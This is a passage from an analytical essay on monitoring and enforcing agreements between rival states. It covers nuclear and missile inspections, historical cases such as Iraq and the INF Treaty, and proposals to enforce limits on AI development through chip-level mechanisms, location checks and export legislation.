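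In the model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something they both want. In each round, A can offer B a share or take costly action against it, such as starting a war or an arms race. B can try to arm secretly, and it chooses whether to allow monitoring. If it doesn't, A has to rely on its own spies and satellites.

Without a deal, B tries to arm, and A either tolerates this or acts against it. Under a deal, A offers B better terms for as long as it detects no attempt. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, the deal can deter B from cheating only if

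[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, which A learns of at once, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed attempt. S is what the deal saves the two states, and so the most that A can offer B as a reward. W is how much better off B would be if the attempt succeeded than if A caught and punished B, and k is the cost of trying. This is the compliance condition again, with the lost reward as the penalty.

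Suppose an attempt to cheat costs 1 and has a 10% chance of bringing B a gain of 30. Cheating is then worth 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. If the deal saves the two states 4 by preventing a war, the chance of exposure must be at least one half to deter B, because 0.5 × 4 = 2. A successful attempt is always exposed, so A must detect at least 44% of failed ones (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.5). Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

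The deal must also be safe for B, which is the security requirement. B needs at least 2 of the 4 that the deal saves, because it could otherwise expel the inspectors and try to arm. That leaves at most 2 for A. If the inspectors' discoveries would improve A's prospects in a war by more than 2, A will prefer to attack.

The next table compares a country that keeps few secrets near the inspected sites with one that keeps many there, on the assumption that any advantage A gains in a war is B's loss.

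| Failed attempts that A detects | Enough to deter B? | A's advantage, few secrets | A's advantage, many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | no | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 60% | yes | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 90% | yes | 1.8 | 5.4 |

With few secrets nearby, inspections that detect 60% or 90% of attempts deter B without raising A's advantage above 2. With many secrets nearby, A's advantage exceeds 2 once it detects more than a third of attempts, but detecting only a third doesn't deter B. No level of inspection works in that case, even though both states would gain from a deal they could trust each other to keep.

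In the model, the two states would always reach a deal if inspectors could learn only whether B was complying, however tempting it was to cheat. They could make the inspections as thorough as necessary, and A wouldn't need to know B's aims. In practice, inspections reveal more than compliance. They reduce A's need to trust B but create a new commitment problem for A, which must convince B that it won't exploit what it learns.

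How serious this is depends partly on what the agreement limits. A state needs large plants to produce the uranium or plutonium for a bomb, and there are usually few of them. It can turn the material into a weapon quickly and at many military bases, so a ban on that step needs much more intrusive inspections. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. Countries with a free press and privately owned factories have less to lose from inspections, because outsiders already know more about them.

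Coe and Vaynman use this reasoning to explain why the nuclear agreement between Iran and the United States provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and enrichment plants but not of military bases, an omission that critics saw as a weakness. Inspections of the bases might have helped the United States choose targets for an attack, so Iran might have refused a deal that included them.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

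After the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors tried to find out whether Iraq had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States invaded in 2003 believing that the programmes were still running.

American intelligence could not settle the question alone. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear work before the Gulf War. It then hid most of its biological programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute. Only very intrusive inspections could have reassured the United States, and these threatened Saddam personally. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting him.

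Saddam had good reason to worry about inspections, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites connected with Saddam's security.

American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. But Iraq had reason to keep inspectors out of the palaces whether or not it had any, so the obstruction was weak evidence of them. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman prove that in their model, a state without a deal stays closed to monitoring even if everyone knows it is arming, because openness would only help its enemy.

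They conclude that the United States and Iraq would have avoided war if inspections had not endangered the regime. This assumes that Washington would have left Saddam in power once it was sure he had no weapons. If American leaders also wanted him gone for other reasons, perfect inspections might not have saved him.

The period between the world wars offers a clearer comparison, because the same governments limited some weapons but failed to limit others. The Washington and London naval treaties restrained the building of large warships until the mid-1930s without inspections. Such ships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of a new battleship.

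Air and land forces were harder to monitor from outside, because factories could switch from civilian to military aircraft and countries with conscription could expand their armies quickly. Inspections could have solved this problem, as the Allies had shown when they supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles. France wanted inspections in any general agreement on these forces, but Britain refused.

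British officials feared that inspectors would discover how little war material the country had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France, which was relying on Britain's promise to defend it against Germany, might then have stopped believing that promise. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines. The powers never agreed to limit air or land forces.

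During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that they could count without entering each other's territory. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. The later Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to better satellites.

Satellites were not enough to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles carried on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks (1980 to 1983), the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

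In the second round, the negotiators reduced what inspectors would see. The United States proposed access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing how other missiles worked. Meanwhile, Soviet political leaders decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence, and then accepted inspections.

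The INF case supports the theory well, because the two sides reached a deal after the perceived danger from inspections fell. It also shows that a government's complaints about espionage may not reflect a real military danger. Officials who dislike an agreement for other reasons can make the same complaints, so these are imperfect evidence of why talks failed.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of world military spending over the past two centuries. The share that better inspections would have prevented may be far smaller.

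Outside inspectors could reduce the danger by telling each side only whether the other was complying. But both sides would have to trust the inspectors to report violations and keep everything else secret. The infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might not trust them.

### When a weapon has a civilian twin

Inspection is harder when a technology has both civilian and military uses. Outsiders may be unable to tell the military version from the civilian one, and if the technology has many uses, inspectors who check one may learn about many others.

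| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military version easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since about 1970: the superpowers agreed limits, at first without inspections | Warships: the naval powers agreed limits and checked them through their own intelligence |
| Military version hard to recognise | Nuclear material: most states accept intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: no agreement limits their development |

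Long-range missiles became easier to recognise between the failed talks of 1964 and the agreements of the 1970s. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so the United States wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while larger rockets carried spacecraft from well-known launch pads. Better satellites may therefore be only part of why the later talks succeeded. Later missile treaties, including New START, added inspections of particular military sites.

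States can sometimes accept close inspection of technology whose purpose is hard to identify from outside, as they have with nuclear technology. Enrichment plants can serve power stations or bombs. Because nuclear plants are few and separate from most other military activity, inspectors who visit them learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. In the 1960s, West German officials worried that inspectors might steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

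Anti-satellite weapons are difficult on both counts. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also damage it. In talks during the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in a ban. The United States said the shuttle was not a weapon but found no acceptable way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections thorough enough to verify a ban might expose other military and civilian secrets. Three sets of talks between 1978 and 1989 ended without an agreement.

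The Biological Weapons Convention is an exception, since it bans weapons whose development is hard to tell from medical or industrial work. But it has no effective verification system, so its members still depend heavily on each other's good faith. Military AI could raise both difficulties, which is one reason for proposals to monitor computer chips instead of software.

### When doubt helps

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, sufficiently good monitoring makes a rival's aims irrelevant. Governments often have to accept weaker monitoring, so they still need to judge how likely the rival is to cheat. Vaynman argues that uncertainty about this can make an agreement more likely. A state that expects its rival to cheat does not sign, while one that expects cooperation may manage with an informal understanding. Either may come to want a formal agreement as it becomes less sure what its rival will do.

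The trust game can reproduce this pattern. As before, A gains 3 from an honest partner and loses 5 to a cheat. Suppose that an agreement requiring only written reports costs A 0.2 and reduces its loss from cheating to 3. An agreement with intensive inspections costs 1 and reduces the loss to 0.5. A's average payoffs are then:

| Chance that B will comply | Informal understanding | Agreement with reports | Agreement with inspections |
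|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.60 | 2.50 | 1.83 |
| 80% | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| 50% | −1.00 | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 10% | −4.20 | −2.60 | −1.15 |

If A's confidence that B will comply falls from 95% to 80%, A does best to replace the informal understanding with an agreement that requires reports, which Vaynman calls hedging. If A starts out thinking that B has only a 10% chance of complying, it does best to stay out of any arrangement, for a payoff of 0. If its estimate then rises to 50%, A should try an agreement, but only with intensive inspections. Vaynman calls this risking. In both cases A becomes less certain about what B will do, although its opinion of B gets worse in the first and better in the second.

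Vaynman finds that such doubt often comes from domestic politics. A new leader, a reshuffled cabinet or public unrest can make foreign observers less sure that a country's policy will continue. They may respond before they know whether the change is for the better.

The INF Treaty is one of her main cases. In September 1987, President Reagan's advisers met him in a Miami hotel and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. The amount of verification was first on their list of unresolved issues. Soviet officials also had reasons for uncertainty. In late 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had discussed Reagan's falling popularity, the Iran–Contra scandal and his party's losses in the midterm elections. The two leaders signed the treaty in December 1987.

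We cannot tell from this case alone whether doubt helped. American officials may have become more hopeful about Gorbachev because they had learned something true about him, and the new inspection methods would have made an agreement easier under any leaders. Political upheaval is also far more common than arms control, so most upheavals must pass without an agreement. Vaynman claims only that volatility makes agreements more likely on average, and her statistical analysis of many agreements tests that better than any single treaty could.

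## Can limits on AI development be enforced through computer chips?

An agreement to limit AI development would face both difficulties that caused the talks on anti-satellite weapons to fail. Outsiders cannot easily tell a dangerous AI model from a harmless one, and the laboratories that build models have many other secrets to protect. A finished model is also a file that its owner can copy without anyone noticing. Many proposals therefore focus on compute, the processing capacity needed to train and run AI systems, usually measured in chips or operations performed.

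*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for enforcing limits through chips. Training a large model takes buildings and a great deal of electricity, so others can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips. Engineers can count the operations used in training, which gives a rough measure of what a model may be able to do. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 10,000 chips would reach that number in about 29 days.

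Very few firms can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips need. Three firms make the necessary memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A monitor could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories, much as nuclear inspectors watch a small number of enrichment plants.

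### What a chip could report or refuse

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports on or limits what the chip does. The simplest kind reports the chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. A slow network can also delay the reply, so a late reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

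Other mechanisms would record the work a chip has done. A meter could count its operations. The chip could also save periodic snapshots of the model in training, and inspectors could later repeat parts of the training and compare the results. They could check a random sample of chips. If 2% of the chips at a site had done undeclared work, checking 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided the records were genuine.

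A third idea is to limit the links between chips. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly. One proposal would allow fast links only within an approved group of chips and keep other connections below one gigabyte a second, so that nobody could join many groups into one large cluster.

Chips could also require a licence that expires. In a design by the researcher James Petrie, thousands of small circuits across a chip each control an essential part of it. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops its part of the chip unless a new licence with a valid signature has arrived. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. A milder scheme would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal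 speed.

Remote shutdown uses the same mechanisms. The authority that issues licences stops renewing them for a particular owner, or the chip stops when it can't confirm its location. The advantage over most of the penalties described so far is that shutdown takes effect if the enforcer does nothing, whereas King Stephen had to act against his hostage and didn't. But an honest owner's chips would also stop if the licensing authority broke down or had a dispute with the owner's government.

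### A device that both sides can examine

Rival states rarely agree on an outside inspector they both trust. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose giving the inspector's job to a device. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor, and all data entering or leaving the chip would have to pass through it. This processor would record what the chip did and sign statements about it with a secret key. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would erase the key so that the device could no longer sign anything. That system could also permanently disable the chip.

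The designs and code would be public, so each state could have its own engineers study them, then take apart a sample of devices to check that they matched the published versions. Governments would also have to monitor the factories that made the devices, because a sound design doesn't help if the manufacturer doesn't follow it.

Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. The guarantee processors in a data centre would add up their counts and produce one signed statement that the total for a given model was within the limit. The other state could check the signature without learning the exact total, how the laboratory had trained the model, or what the model could do.

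The devices could stop there and leave governments to respond to violations. In a stricter version, they would also block forbidden work. Changing the rules would require the signatures of several key states or a large majority of members. Each device would block its chip entirely unless it installed regular updates, perhaps every three months. No state could then leave the agreement overnight, and a terrorist group indifferent to punishment would face the same limits as everyone else.

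Even the strict version would not permanently bind states that can make chips, since they could go back to producing ordinary ones. Once they did, its protection would last only until they had built up a useful stock. This delay is the agreement's breakout time, the time an actor needs, after leaving or breaking an agreement, to do the harm it was meant to prevent.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game theory model to examine whether states would want to leave an agreement limiting AI development. They find that the agreement is stable under three conditions. Violations must be detected quickly enough that a state that broke the agreement would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race that followed. States must believe that such a race carries at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. They must also consider winning it less than 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement.

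To combine these figures roughly, suppose the agreement is worth 1 to a state, winning the race is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth nothing. A state that breaks the agreement can expect 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as it gets by staying. But a state that values winning at 3 can expect about 2, so it leaves. If devices only verify compliance, the agreement therefore still depends on how much its members want to win.

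The devices would also be unable to detect how people used the results of a computation. A search for weaknesses in a computer system looks the same whether the user means to repair them or exploit them.

### What exists and what is only designed

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of their proposal is feasible, but they expect that high physical security could take several years to achieve and that early versions may be less secure. Ansari reviewed the published research on other mechanisms and rated 20 of them by readiness. The table shows the main ones.

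| Readiness | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Site inspections; export controls; cloud companies' billing records; power monitoring that detects large sites; licensing that relies on developers' own reports |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software; a registry of chips; identity checks on cloud customers; limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip |
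| Needs research and development | Meters on chips; proof of how a model was trained; flexible guarantees; off-switches and licences enforced by the chip |
| Speculative | Limits on links built into chips; training that starts only after several parties have signed |

Most measures in the first row depend on cooperative companies or on a government's legal power over them. For example, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who want to disguise their training. Rival states would mostly need the mechanisms in the third row, which do not yet exist in a form those states could rely on.

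Parts of the necessary meters already exist. The H100 has counters that track its operations and a protected area that can sign statements. But engineers designed the counters for finding faults and the protected area for customers who share a rented machine, so neither has to withstand an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters for enforcing limits, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely enough. If work had started in April 2026, when Ansari's survey appeared, meters would be in wide use between late 2031 and early 2034.

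Ansari argues that chips don't have to withstand every attack. A state with the best laboratories could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing this to thousands would be impractical, and inspectors might find the damage. The protection only has to make cheating cost companies and criminals more than complying, and leave evidence when a state cheats. Protection that meets this standard makes punishment more likely, but cheating is still possible, so someone must be willing to punish it.

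### Location checks in law and in use

Location checks have come closest to general use, though for a narrower purpose than enforcing a treaty. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved some there through other countries. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act to make this smuggling easier to detect.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill does not require unannounced inspections.

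The bill was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress still had to vote on the final package.

The industry's statements about whether tracking was feasible gave legislators little help. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could meet the requirements, but they never put this in writing and the company did not confirm it.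 A firm that expects tracking to reduce its sales has reason to call it infeasible whether or not it is, just as a state in Fearon's model has reason to exaggerate what it would fight for.

Nvidia has a software tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, the tool already covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide.

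Customers install the software themselves. It estimates location partly from network delays, and Nvidia does not automatically receive every customer's data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave no starting date for the new requirement. The same article says the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research group, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, which is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China but not which building it is in.

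These measures help a verifier, but Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) notes that the Chip Security Act would reveal diverted chips without disabling them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before going online. Both bills would let the US government restrain foreign buyers, but they would not give China or anyone else a way to check what American laboratories do with their own chips. A treaty would have to provide such a check.

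### Chips that nobody has declared

A mechanism on a chip cannot restrain someone who uses other chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, divide enforcement into three problems: preventing violations at monitored sites, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements. All eight included measures for monitored sites and new chips, but two had none for finding undeclared chips.

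They expect enforcement at monitored sites and control of new chips to remain possible. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt production at the few relevant chip factories. As the compute needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible first, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings.

| Size of site | Power needed | Can satellites identify it? | Known data centres with at least this much power |
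|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 chips | 10 megawatts | Mostly, if nobody has hidden it | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 chips | 1 megawatt | Much less reliably | Somewhere between the other two |
| 100 chips | 0.1 megawatts | No | 10,000 to 30,000 |

Large data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment, which is unusual for buildings of their size. Smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as offices and hospitals. In one test, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

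The number of innocent sites also grows as inspectors look for smaller sites. If a method wrongly flags 5% of them, inspectors would have between 17 and 66 false alarms to investigate when looking for 10-megawatt sites, and between 500 and 1,500 when looking for 0.1-megawatt sites, not counting false alarms from buildings that are not data centres.

The research group Epoch AI has used public documents and satellite images to identify facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch looked only for large facilities, so the other 85% are not necessarily hidden. It also traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million. That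 gives a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

Suppose training a forbidden model takes 30,000 chips running for a month, and better methods halve the compute needed each year. After one year, training takes 15,000 chips, still enough to be detected by satellite. After two years, it takes 7,500, which draw less power than the 10-megawatt limit. If the chance of detection then drops from 80% to 10%, the penalty must be eight times as large to deter the same violation.

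A treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025 would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips, about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. It would therefore have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records and informants for most of the sites it covers.

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but the limit assumes that nobody is trying to hide. If a state did try, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to conceal.

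Informants could reveal some sites that satellites miss. A bill that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would give people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines (*Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*). But small sites have fewer employees who could report them. Keeping new chips from reaching undeclared sites would help more, because inspectors would then have to search only for chips that already existed when the agreement began.

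### Spying, better algorithms and control of the switch

Monitoring compute runs into the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described. The same data centre may train commercial models and do intelligence work. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that an inspector who checks a training limit could also learn how quickly a country can assemble compute and where its bottlenecks are. Even brief reports, combined with other information, could reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Improvements in AI could therefore make monitoring more accurate but also make countries less willing to accept it.

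The flexible guarantee devices are meant to address this objection by releasing only the statement that the agreement requires. Daley similarly asks for "filterability", meaning that the inspected state should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work for a whole treaty against a hostile state. Some doubt would remain in any case, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests and the United States asked for seven, though Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology.

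Algorithmic progress weakens compute limits even where monitoring works perfectly. A limit of 10²⁵ operations may exclude dangerous models today but allow them in a few years. Developers can also improve a finished model with far less compute than its training took, or let it work longer on each question. Limits on the links between chips have a similar problem, because new methods can train models with about a hundredth of the usual data traffic. Companies have used such methods to train models on chips on different continents, though only up to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

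Defenders of compute limits reply that regulators can lower the limits as methods improve, and that governments could update the rules on guarantee devices without negotiating a new treaty. But lower limits would cover smaller sites, which inspectors cannot find. Petrie and colleagues accept that their devices could govern only the models that need the most compute, but suggest that the devices could keep those models on approved hardware, so that control continues after training. In Daley's more modest main example, the United States and China only declare large training runs in advance, which warns each side of what the other may soon have. This use seems more realistic, since a warning can be valuable even if it misses some smaller projects.

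Remote shutdown of chips raises an objection about sovereignty, because it would give the few states that control chip production, above all the United States, power over other countries' economies. Ansari regards this as a political problem that engineering cannot solve. The International Atomic Energy Agency, by contrast, inspects nuclear sites but cannot turn off a reactor. Nvidia's chief security officer raised a separate objection in 2025, arguing that building a shutdown switch into chips "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

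Petrie and colleagues argue that devices which only verify compliance would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. For devices that enforce rules, they propose that several major states would have to approve each rule, which would make it hard for one state to use the system for its own ends. But a group of close allies might all approve a rule aimed at a common rival.

Controlling chips may also weaken the concentration of supply that makes control possible. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules lead the rival country to develop its own chips faster. Experts disagree about how close China is to supplying itself. Some put it generations behind in key equipment, while others describe Chinese chips that approach recent Western designs. A country that could supply itself would have less reason to accept foreign devices in its data centres, and an agreement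 without it would leave out one of the states the others most wanted to bind.

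## Does enforced restraint hide what an actor would do if free?

Hostages, inspections and locked devices let others rely on an actor, whether its intentions are good or bad, while the enforcement lasts. If the enforcement ends, they may have learned almost nothing from years of good conduct about what the actor will do next. They would have learned more by leaving the actor free, but they would have risked harm.

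### What A gives up by enforcing

In the trust game, if A relies on B, A gains 3 when B is honest and loses 5 when B betrays it, so A should rely on an unrestrained B only if B is more than 62.5% likely to be trustworthy. Suppose A thinks the chance is 50% and may deal with B twice. B will be unrestrained the second time, so it will be honest if it is trustworthy and betray A if it is not.

If B is also free the first time, A can learn from what B does. Suppose trustworthy actors hold back from betrayal 90% of the time, since even they make mistakes, and untrustworthy ones hold back 30% of the time. If B holds back, A's belief that B is trustworthy rises from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, and A should rely on B again. If B betrays A, that belief falls to 12.5%.

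Under full enforcement, both types of B always hold back, so A's belief that B is trustworthy stays at 50%. A then has no reason to rely on B once enforcement ends, and a trustworthy B loses a partner it could have kept.

| First dealing | Trustworthy actors hold back | Untrustworthy actors hold back | A's belief after B holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is free, and ill-meaning actors are impatient | 90% | 30% | 75% |
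| B is free, and ill-meaning actors are patient | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Full enforcement | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Weaker enforcement hides less of what an actor would do if free. In the earlier example with three types, a penalty of 4 restrained the conscientious and self-interested types but not the hostile one. If B complies under that penalty, A can rule out hostility, and the chance that B is conscientious rises from 50% to 56%.

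A loses a lot by removing enforcement to see how B behaves. In the first dealing, A can expect 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, which is 3.2 less than the certain 3 under enforcement. In return, there is a 60% chance that B holds back, after which relying on it again brings an average of 1. If the two dealings are the same size, the expected gain is only 0.6. A should therefore give up enforcement only if the second dealing is more than about 5.3 times as large as the first.

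### Ill-meaning actors who can wait

An untrustworthy B may also notice that the second dealing is larger. By holding back in the first, B gives up only the extra 2 that betrayal would have brought. If A then relies on B in a dealing 5.3 times as large, B can take more than 26. The conditions that make the experiment worthwhile for A therefore also give an untrustworthy B a reason to spoil it by behaving well at first.

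If patient, untrustworthy actors hold back 80% of the time when free, B's restraint raises A's belief that B is trustworthy only to 53%. A would then stay out of the second dealing whether or not it had enforced restraint in the first, so enforcement destroys little useful information. With these numbers, seeing B choose freely can change A's decision only if untrustworthy actors hold back less than 54% of the time.

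The rising states that Yoder studies can wait in the same way. A declining state is usually easier to judge, because others have already seen how it behaved at the peak of its power, when little constrained it. Early good conduct by a rising state is still some evidence against the worst aims, because in models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently do not wait, even if acting early provokes opposition.

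Well-meaning states may also fail to cooperate early on, because a rising state that likes the existing order may leave a stronger power to maintain it. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the protectionist United States opposed an open world economy or was happy to benefit from one that Britain maintained. If trustworthy actors hold back 60% of the time and patient pretenders 80%, seeing an actor hold back lowers A's belief that it is trustworthy from 50% to 43%.

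A can make pretending less attractive by limiting how much it will entrust to B after good conduct. Suppose the second dealing is six times as large as the first, so that an untrustworthy B could take 30 by waiting. If A binds itself to entrust B with no more than a twentieth of that dealing, B can gain at most 1.5, less than the 2 it gives up by holding back. An untrustworthy B then does better to betray A at once, so a B that holds back is probably trustworthy. But A must keep to the limit even after it is convinced, because if B expects A to drop it, B again has a reason to pretend.

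Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* (2019) models the limited containment of a rising state. In the model, containment makes the rising state's cooperation believable enough to dissuade the declining state from preventive war, even when power shifts a great deal, but it also causes some competition between states whose goals are compatible. Schram and Yoder, in *Putting Yourself Out There*, similarly argue that the option of limited conflict can help potential adversaries build trust, although policymakers often regard such conflict as destabilising.

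### What accepting a constraint reveals

If B can decide whether to accept the constraint, A may be able to protect itself and still learn about B. Suppose 80% of trustworthy actors would accept the constraint, but only 40% of untrustworthy ones would. Acceptance then raises A's belief that B is trustworthy from 50% to 67%, and refusal lowers it to 25%. Watching an impatient B act freely could raise that belief to 75%, but A would have to risk leaving B unconstrained, and 67% is already enough to justify relying on B later.

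A's belief stays at 67% when B later complies, because both types comply once they are bound. A learns only from B's decision to accept, and only if B could have refused. If refusal would bring ruinous sanctions or an invasion, nearly all actors of both types accept, and A's belief stays near 50%.

The two types of actor must also lose different amounts by accepting the constraint, as Raub found for hostages. An ill-meaning actor loses more from a permanent restriction, because it gives up a betrayal that a well-meaning actor never intended. It loses little from a restriction that will lapse before the best opportunity for betrayal. If 75% of untrustworthy actors would accept a temporary restriction, acceptance raises A's belief that the actor is trustworthy only to 52%.

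### Do treaties constrain states or select them?

States usually comply with the treaties they sign. Treaties may restrain them, or they may sign only treaties that match what they already intended to do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argued that compliance is often high because treaties require little more than states would have done anyway.

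Two articles published together in 2005 tested these explanations on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. Governments that accept it promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, for example by stopping importers from buying foreign currency. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had accepted the obligation restricted payments in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for governments that had not.

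The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated that accepting Article VIII made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, objected that the countries that signed already differed from the others. The IMF usually encouraged a government to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before signature. Comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixes the effect of signing with differences that existed beforehand.

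Some of these differences, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy, are hard to measure. Von Stein used a statistical model that allowed unmeasured factors to affect both the decision to sign and later conduct. In this model, the treaty's estimated effect was 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted its restrictions and almost nothing after that. By this estimate, selection explained 31% to 95% of the effect the standard method had found.

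Von Stein concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen, because qualifying for it takes effort that unwilling governments won't make. The most informative evidence therefore came before the treaty bound them, when governments removed restrictions they could still have kept. Even that evidence should be discounted somewhat, because governments were least likely to restrict payments in the year they signed and became more likely to do so afterwards. Some probably held off on restrictions so that they would qualify.

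Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that expects to break a promise has reason not to sign. One that signs may still be tempted to break it later, but will then try harder to comply because its reputation is at stake. They added that governments may remove restrictions early because they plan to sign, in which case the treaty partly caused the earlier change too.

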